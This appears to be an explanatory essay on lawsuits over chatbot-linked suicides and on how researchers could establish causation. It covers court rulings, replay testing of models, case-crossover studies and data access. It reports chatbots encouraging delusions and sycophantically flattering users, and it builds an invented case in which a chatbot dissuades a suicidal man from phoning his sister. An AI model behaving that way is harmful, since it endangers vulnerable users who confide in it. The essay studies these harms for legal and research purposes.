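Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, usually including the accused's guilty state of mind. The closest precedent is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for the suicide of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. Carter, then 17, had encouraged him for days by text message to kill himself.

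The judge based her conviction on more than those texts. He found that Roy became frightened and stopped partway through the attempt, and that Carter told him to continue and then did nothing to get help. Roy had broken the chain of causation by stopping, but in the judge's view Carter's instruction re-established it. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free-speech defence.

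Carter's case shows that a court can find that words caused a suicide, even under the stricter criminal standard. The proof rested on a specific sequence, though, in which Roy wavered, Carter gave him an instruction, and he obeyed. She gave it by telephone, and the main evidence was her own later message to a friend. A chat log would be better evidence of the words and their timing. But Carter knew Roy and what he was doing, whereas a prosecutor in a case against OpenAI would have to prove that employees who may never have read the conversation acted recklessly or intentionally.

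California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The word "deliberately" makes the law hard to use against a chatbot company, because careless design isn't a deliberate attempt to help someone die. Families who want to use the law to prove negligence face the same problem.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*. To convict the company as an accomplice, prosecutors would ordinarily have to show that someone intended to help with the crime. Nothing in the published messages suggests that any employee knew of the gunman before the attack. Even without filing charges, prosecutors can use an investigation to demand internal documents that outsiders have never seen.

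### Why states sue over deception

Florida's civil suit has ten counts. Some, such as negligence and strict liability, raise all the difficulties the families face. In others, Florida accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued in October rely mainly on the allegation that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.

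A state can usually win a deception case without proving that anyone was hurt. It must show that the company said something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something they cared about. If a company advertises a smoke alarm as reliable when it fails one time in four, the state can sue before any house burns down. A court can then impose penalties and order the company to change its advertising.

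| Claim | What the plaintiff mainly has to prove | Must the chatbot have contributed to a particular death? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, over a death | Carelessness by a company that owed a duty | Yes |
| Strict product liability, over a death | A defective design or a missing warning | Yes |
| Deceptive practices, brought by a state | A claim likely to mislead consumers | Usually not |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with public health or safety | No, but it must have contributed to widespread harm |
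| Manslaughter, as in Carter's case | Reckless conduct that caused the death | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt |

This makes some weak evidence of causation much more useful. A simulated-user test can show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI said, even though it can't show that ChatGPT led anyone to suicide. The October complaints also challenge the company's "12+" and "13+" age ratings for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states would have to show that such statements misled people when OpenAI made them, since a company can break a promise it meant to keep.

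OpenAI can reply that general words like "safe" express an opinion and that it warned users about errors. ABA Journal reports that similar warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case brought by a radio host. They may help less here, because a parent who reads that ChatGPT can make mistakes will probably think of wrong dates and bad arithmetic, not a chatbot approving of a child's suicide.

A state can prove deception without proving that ChatGPT caused the deaths in its complaint. Florida could therefore win penalties for misleading parents while the allegation that vulnerable people were "encouraged into suicide" remained untested. So far, the courts have mostly been deciding where to hear Florida's suit. In September a federal judge sent it back to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). With the eight October suits, nine state courts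 may now consider similar claims, and they could reach different conclusions.

### What judges have ruled

The most important ruling so far is Judge Conway's in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the suit go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to Rinkerman, she held that Character.AI could count as a product for claims about its design, that the defendants owed a duty of care, and that Garcia had adequately alleged negligence per se under a Florida law against the sexual exploitation of children online.

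Conway also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying part of the product and helping Character.AI do wrong. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stresses that she sufficiently alleged Google knew of the dangers. Google says it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. This part of the ruling may matter more now that Character.AI is bankrupt, since future plaintiffs will want a defendant that can pay.

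In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. Character.AI settled with the family in January 2026, which ended the case before any higher court had reviewed the ruling, so other judges may follow it but don't have to. In a related Colorado case brought by the Montoya family, the two sides told the court on 6 January that they had agreed in principle to settle and asked it to pause the case while they finalised the terms.

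The California proceeding has involved more cases, but judges there have decided less. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy placed 12 suits under common management as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. He didn't consider whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone, and the official title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, which numbered 33 by December.

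Coordination lets the families share the cost of obtaining internal documents and avoids contradictory rulings on common questions. It can't settle causation for all the cases at once, because each user had a different history and read different replies. According to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, the families' lawyers predicted at a July hearing that there would soon be at least 50 suits, and the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial date seems to have been announced.

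Seeborg's April 2026 ruling in the Soelberg litigation was also procedural. It let the federal and state suits proceed at the same time. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

Joshi's suit could produce a more informative ruling, because OpenAI's motion to dismiss it raises both foreseeability and the duty to warn. No decision on that motion has been reported. A ruling would probably also influence the suit that Reese Gourley, a survivor of the same shooting, filed in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

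### How judges screen expert evidence

If any of these cases reaches a jury, the judge will first decide which scientific experts may testify. Federal judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. They consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often the expert's method gives wrong answers. The side that calls the expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. Florida's courts use a similar test, and California's judges can exclude opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis.

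An expert who cited higher depression among frequent users as evidence that chatbots cause suicide would risk having that testimony excluded. The survey that found this link measured depression only once and didn't measure suicide. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude experts whose conclusion was too far removed from the studies they relied on. The experts had linked a man's lung cancer to industrial chemicals partly because infant mice developed tumours after receiving huge doses.

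More modest expert opinions have a better chance of being admitted. A psychologist could describe the randomised trials in which a sycophantic chatbot changed how people felt about others. A psychiatrist could compare a user's chat log with his medical records and explain which changes came first. Neither opinion proves the whole claim. If a judge excludes the family's only expert on an essential point, the family may lose before trial.

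Families may also argue that jurors don't need a scientist to understand encouragement. That argument is strongest when a user wavers, reads a reply that urges him on and acts within minutes. It is much weaker when they claim that months of flattery caused psychosis, because most jurors know little about how psychosis begins.

### What the social media cases add

Lawsuits over social media are several years ahead of those over chatbots. Thousands of plaintiffs say that platforms harmed children's mental health, and courts are trying a few test cases, called bellwethers, to see how juries respond. In Los Angeles, a judge let jurors consider a claim of this kind against Meta and YouTube, and the jurors found against both companies, accepting that a design had contributed to psychological harm.

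That verdict doesn't decide the next case. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a lawyer for the second and third plaintiffs wanted to combine their trials, while Meta called the two "fundamentally different cases". Before a later round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home could explain a teenager's distress, but hearing about it could also prejudice jurors against the family. Judges will face the same problem in chatbot cases when companies bring up a user's earlier illness, drinking or quarrels with parents.

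In the states' case against Meta, a federal judge mostly refused to let either side win without a trial and planned one for August 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind the judge (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). A judge who refuses at that stage has usually seen enough evidence on both sides to need a trial. The states had to meet a higher standard than Garcia did, because they could no longer rely on allegations alone.

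Meta settled that August. The states had also accused it of collecting children's data without proper consent, which they could prove without showing any effect on mental health. We therefore can't judge from the settlement how strong the evidence of psychological harm was.

A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, TikTok and other companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The decision may matter less in suits by injured children or states, because a district's losses are less direct than an injured child's and states have broader powers than school districts. But OpenAI will probably cite it to argue that a public nuisance claim is the wrong way to deal with a chatbot.

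## What investigation could show that a model contributed?

No published investigation of a death linked to a chatbot seems to have combined everything the company, the family and the doctors know. An invented case shows what that would involve. Owen, 24, dies by suicide one night in May after eight months of talking to a general-purpose chatbot. At 11.40 that evening he writes that he is close to killing himself and is thinking of phoning his sister. A minute later the chatbot replies that he doesn't owe anyone a call and that she would only panic. At 11.47 he writes that the chatbot is right and he won't wake her.

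### Securing the record

Owen's parents can download his messages, with their dates and times, if they can get into his account. The company holds the other records, which should show which version of the model answered him, what the chatbot's memory contained that night, whether the conversation triggered any safety flags, and whether an employee reviewed them. They should also include the system instructions, hidden text that a developer puts before every conversation. The investigator needs to get all of this before anyone deletes it. A specialist can then calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would be different if anyone later changed even one letter.

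In February, Owen complained about his family, and the chatbot saved a note in its memory saying that he preferred to keep them out of his problems. The note was in the model's context during the May conversation, but someone reading only that conversation would not know this.

The investigator also needs Owen's phone, which shows that his former girlfriend texted him at 11.44 to say she had met someone else. The chat log alone would make the chatbot look like the only influence on him in those seven minutes.

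### Reconstructing the person's life

The next step is a psychological autopsy, in which an investigator reconstructs a dead person's life and state of mind, mainly by interviewing people who knew them. Edwin Shneidman developed the method to help decide whether a suspicious death was a suicide or a killing, according to *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut*. Interviewers combine open questions with standard questionnaires that can support a psychiatric diagnosis.

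The people they interview know how the story ended, which can affect what they remember. *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary* tried to limit this by checking coroners' files and doctors' records. Some relatives also refuse to take part. *Suicide or accident?*, a study of people who died before age 16, had a response rate of only 45%, and the researchers thought teachers and friends could have told them more. *The epistemology of death* points out that grief and guilt can distort anyone's account, and relatives who are suing have a further reason to remember the person as happier.

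Owen's relatives and doctor say he had been depressed since he was 19 and had lost his job in March. His sister says he phoned her on two earlier bad nights and came to stay with her both times. Her account may be the most useful the investigator hears, because it is evidence about what would have happened if he had called her in May. His phone's call and location records confirm the calls and visits, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on her memory.

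### Matching changes in intent to replies

The investigator can then ask one group of clinicians to read Owen's messages with the chatbot's replies hidden and score how strongly he intended to die. A second group scores the replies. To keep both groups from guessing the outcome, the investigator mixes in logs from people who survived similar nights. Suppose Owen's scores rise slowly after he loses his job, dip at 11.40 when he mentions his sister, and jump at 11.47.

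*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the logs of the 19 delusional users from the study by Moore and colleagues, modelling how the effect of each delusional message built up and faded over later messages. A statistical model in which chatbot and user influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

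Mehta and colleagues caution that this kind of timing is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it, because something outside the log could have affected the user. The text message from Owen's former girlfriend is an example. It could explain why he felt worse, but he gave the chatbot's advice as his reason for not calling his sister.

### Replaying the conversation

The investigator can test the model itself by giving it Owen's conversation up to 11.40, with the same instructions and memory, and letting it answer again. The answers will vary, so suppose the investigator runs the test 1,000 times and the model discourages the call in 620 of them. A safer model, also tested 1,000 times on the same conversation, discourages the call in 20.

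These results would show that the reply was not a fluke and that a better one was available. The investigator could also delete the February note and rerun the test. If the model then discouraged the call only 100 times, the memory feature would account for most of the problem. If the original model had discouraged the call just once in 1,000 attempts, its reply would have had the same effect on Owen, but it would be harder to argue that the company should have found the fault in testing.

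*DelusionEval* used this method on real logs. For each user message, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far, recorded one reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next message. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models, encouraged delusions or behaved in related ways in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. But when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, its rate was only 50.3%. Some of that fall was inevitable because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages with harmful replies, and the same model would often give a less harmful reply on a second try. The rerun also lacked the original system instructions and memory, and leaving these out can make a model look safer than it was.

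Leaving out earlier messages can have the same effect. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

OpenAI has the tools for this kind of test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying about 1.3 million past conversations on newer models. Its estimates of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were off by a factor of about 10. Outsiders can still test GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That version may differ from the one a particular user talked to.

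Investigators can't replay Owen's log to learn how he would have responded to the safer model. Once that model gives a different answer, his real next message no longer fits, and the rest of the log can't be used for the comparison. A second language model could play Owen, but that would only show what that model writes when asked to play him.

The investigator therefore has to estimate how likely Owen would have been to phone his sister if the chatbot had encouraged him to, and how likely he would have been to survive if he had phoned. Suppose that experts who have read all the evidence put the first chance between 50% and 80% and the second between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a chance of survival between 30% (0.5 × 0.6) and 72% (0.8 × 0.9), leaving aside other ways in which a better reply might have helped. A civil court requires a chance above 50%, so honest experts could still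 disagree about the result. Their disagreement would be about Owen and his sister, because the investigation would already have settled what the model did and could have done.

### Comparing people with themselves

Even a perfect investigation of Owen's death couldn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. Researchers can study that with a case-crossover study, which compares the time just before each suicide with other times in the same person's life. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* used this method. If someone died on Monday 8 March 2010, the study compared that day with the other Mondays in the same month. Because this method compares each person with himself, fixed traits such as sex or genes can't explain the result.

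The design suits short-lived influences, such as being drunk. *Alcohol Abuse and Suicide Attempt in Iran* applied it to 305 people who had attempted suicide, looking at what they drank in the six hours before the attempt. *Focus on*, a review of alcohol and injuries, describes studies that compared drinking in the six hours before an injury with drinking in the same hours a day or a week earlier. Drinking raised the odds of injury by a factor of 3.2 to 5.7.

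Now suppose that 200 people who survived a suicide attempt share their chat logs. Thirty of them received a dangerous reply in the 24 hours before the attempt but not on the same day a week earlier, and 10 had the opposite pattern. The other 160 had such a reply on both days or neither, so they don't affect the result. The odds ratio is 30 / 10, or 3. (The Swedish researchers could also use Mondays after the death, since the date of an anniversary is fixed, but a study of chats can use only earlier days.)

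That ratio of 3 would still be weak evidence against the chatbot. People are usually more distressed on the day of an attempt than a week earlier, so they probably write more about suicide and have more chances to receive a bad reply. Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove this confounding, because it only controls for things that stay the same.

Investigators could get around this problem because language models' replies are partly random. Suppose replays show that a certain kind of message has a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous reply, and 100,000 people have sent one. About 10,000 of them will have received a dangerous reply and 90,000 a safe one, purely by chance. How ill they were didn't affect which reply they got, so if the group that got dangerous replies later had more suicide attempts, the replies would be the most likely reason. Companies have in effect been running this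 experiment for years, but nobody appears to have published the results.

### Linking chats to health records

These designs need people's chats and a record of what later happened to those people. Researchers can ask people for both, but many won't or can't supply them, and asking leaves out anyone who has died. For *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* (2021), Areán, Pratap and colleagues interviewed 62 people who had attempted suicide, and only 26 provided their search histories. Of the rest, 17 had technical problems, 15 were unwilling and four had no Google account. The 62 people reported 71 attempts, but the researchers could match searches to only 30, because the others lacked a precise enough date or surviving data. For *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* (2021), Moon, Van Meter and colleagues recruited patients in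 hospital, and 43 patients aged 15 to 30 shared their searches from the previous three months.

Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers who have been in hospital for suicidal behaviour. Several times a day, they would answer short questions about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Researchers could give them a chatbot that saves transcripts automatically, but it would differ from the one they normally use. Or the teenagers could download and share their chats, but this takes effort and lets them leave things out.

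To study deaths, researchers would need to link company records to official ones. The company would label each account, for example "received a dangerous reply in March", and send the label to an independent body with a scrambled version of the user's phone number or email address. A health service would send records of deaths and hospital visits, with the same contact details scrambled in the same way. The body would match the two sets and give researchers a table with no names or messages. Denmark would be a good place to try this because its hospital and death records already share a personal number. Chatbot accounts usually don't include that number, so some matches would still fail.

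### Product changes as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes what some people are exposed to. Chatbot companies have created several since 2025:

| Date | What changed | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ChatGPT gained parental controls, including alerts for some dangers | A new school year; publicity about the Raines' suit; only some families signed up |
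| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, after first limiting their hours | New age checks; holidays; more suits against OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-4o | OpenAI retired several other models the same day |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | New homework tools; a new school year; Meta's settlement over children |

Character.AI's ban is the cleanest of these because it removed most of the exposure at once. The company announced it on 29 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*), and it took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. But teenagers could lie about their age or move to another app. A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that young people who lost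 a companion too suddenly might be at risk of self-harm. A rise in self-harm that December would therefore not show that the chatbots had been keeping teenagers safe, and researchers would need to follow the teenagers for longer.

The retirement of GPT-4o offers limited evidence of whether the model contributed to harm. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it on a given day, and those users were probably unusually attached to it. OpenAI also retired GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models that day (OpenAI, 2026). An earlier change affected far more people. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. A huge number of people moved to a new model within days, but no similar group kept the old one for comparison.

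ChatGPT for Teens changed many things at once, so if teenagers did better afterwards, it would be hard to tell which change had helped. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists break reminders, parental alerts about eating disorders, and a rule that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors or imply that it has feelings.

Researchers can account for some of the other events by using a comparison group. Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fall by 15% among users aged 13 to 17 after the launch and by 5% among those aged 18 to 20. Whatever affected both groups would explain about 5 percentage points of the younger group's fall, which leaves about 10 for the new version. But the start of the school year matters more to a 16-year-old than to a 19-year-old, so researchers should also check how visits changed in both groups each autumn before the launch.

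OpenAI could make a fairer comparison because its system estimates users' ages. It could compare people whose estimates fall just below the cut-off, who get the teenage version, with very similar people just above it, who do not. The company could also give its next safeguard to a random half of accounts a few weeks early. Some users would have to wait for it, but companies often introduce new features gradually.

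### How many people a study needs

Suicide is so rare that even a well-designed study could easily miss a real effect. Suppose that *D* people die in a comparison group, and that using chatbots raises the risk by 20%. An equally large group of users would then have 1.2*D* deaths, a difference of 0.2*D*. Chance typically shifts that difference by about √(*D* + 1.2*D*), or √(2.2*D*). Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the difference must be about 2.8 times as large as the typical shift (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power):

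0.2*D* = 2.8 × √(2.2*D*)

*D* = 2.8² × 2.2 / 0.2² ≈ 430

At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, observing 430 deaths would take 4.3 million person-years, such as 4.3 million people followed for one year or 430,000 for ten. The study would need the same number of person-years among users. At the same rate, following 10,000 users for five years would be expected to record about five deaths. Detecting a 5% rise would take about 64 million person-years in each group.

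The natural experiments are too small by this standard. Character.AI had about 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 210 of those users would die by suicide annually, and the true rate among minors is probably lower. At the same rate, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or 900,000 people, would have about 90 suicides a year.

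Researchers therefore have good reason to count outcomes that are more common than suicide. There are at least 20 non-fatal attempts for every suicide, according to *Suicidal Behavior*, so a study that counts attempts needs a twentieth as many people. The table below shows how many people each group in a study would need to detect a 20% rise. The rate of crisis visits is invented, and the rate of suicidal thoughts is roughly that among US high school students.

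| Outcome | Rate without chatbots | Size of each group | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 10 per 100,000 a year | 4.3 million person-years | Any chance of a quick or cheap answer |
| Suicide attempt | 200 per 100,000 a year | 216,000 person-years | People who die, who may differ from those who survive |
| Hospital visit in a crisis | 500 per 100,000 a year | 86,000 person-years | A clear meaning, since a visit may be a good sign |
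| Suicidal thoughts | 20% in a year | 1,700 people | A close link to death, since most people with such thoughts never attempt suicide |

Crisis visits are the hardest of these to interpret. A chatbot that persuaded people to go to hospital would raise the number of visits while saving lives, so researchers would need to know what condition people were in when they arrived. Suicide attempts are probably the best compromise, although many never lead to a hospital visit, and a chatbot might make attempts more or less dangerous without changing how many people make them.

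### Who could open the data

OpenAI has acknowledged that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies. In its replay research, OpenAI found that outsiders could get useful but less accurate estimates from WildChat, a public collection of chats. This approach may not work for studying suicide, because people in crisis have good reason to avoid a service that publishes what they write.

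Court discovery, which requires each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant evidence, can produce the records needed for a case like Owen's. The families suing OpenAI can ask for model versions, system instructions, flags and internal emails. But judges often keep such material confidential, and if the company settles, the public may never see it. Discovery also mainly yields records of people who were harmed. To find out whether a kind of reply was dangerous, an expert would also need logs from people who received it and were fine, and OpenAI could object that those logs are irrelevant to the lawsuit.

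A regulator can demand information from several companies at once. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's maker, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm before and after release. The companies must also supply statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate inquiry, reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

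As enacted, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicidal users. The law also lets people sue (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). As in Adam Raine's case, the number of referrals is a very poor measure of harm. The reports would be much more useful if they also gave the number of users by age, the number who expressed suicidal intent, and the share of replies that independent graders judged dangerous.

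None of these routes would give researchers the linked records they need. A law could require large companies to let approved researchers run analyses on the companies' computers and take away only the totals. An independent body should approve the research questions in advance and publish every result, so that neither the company nor the researchers could leave out unwelcome findings.

### Privacy

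People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and most never agreed to take part in research. Removing names may not protect them, because the details in a long conversation can identify them. For *DelusionEval*, eight researchers checked the chats by hand after a program had removed identifying information. They still decided they couldn't reliably anonymise the longer conversations, and didn't release them.

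Asking everyone for consent would be most respectful, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the dead can't be asked. Linked records would reduce the privacy problem because researchers would see labels and outcomes instead of messages. A computer program could apply most of the labels, although people would still have to read some chats to check its accuracy. OpenAI's replay research is a partial precedent. The company used only chats from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals.

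A more serious worry is that suicidal people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think someone might read what they write. That could be dangerous for people who have told nobody else. A law could reduce this fear by forbidding anyone to pass research data to police, insurers or employers, but some people won't trust it.

Owen's parents may need his chats to learn why he died, but he may have written things about them that he never wanted them to read. A court could appoint an independent examiner to read everything and give both sides only the relevant passages. The examiner would have to include the chatbot's good replies, so that neither side could choose the excerpts.

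Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen without such rules. A government filing quotes its chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing without permission, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an anonymous bidder has offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its data. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data.

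Deleting the chats would protect users from a careless buyer but would also destroy evidence that families might need, and probably the best record of how teenagers talked to companion chatbots before the ban. The court could instead have an independent custodian keep a sealed copy, open only to the users, to courts and to approved studies that never release the text.
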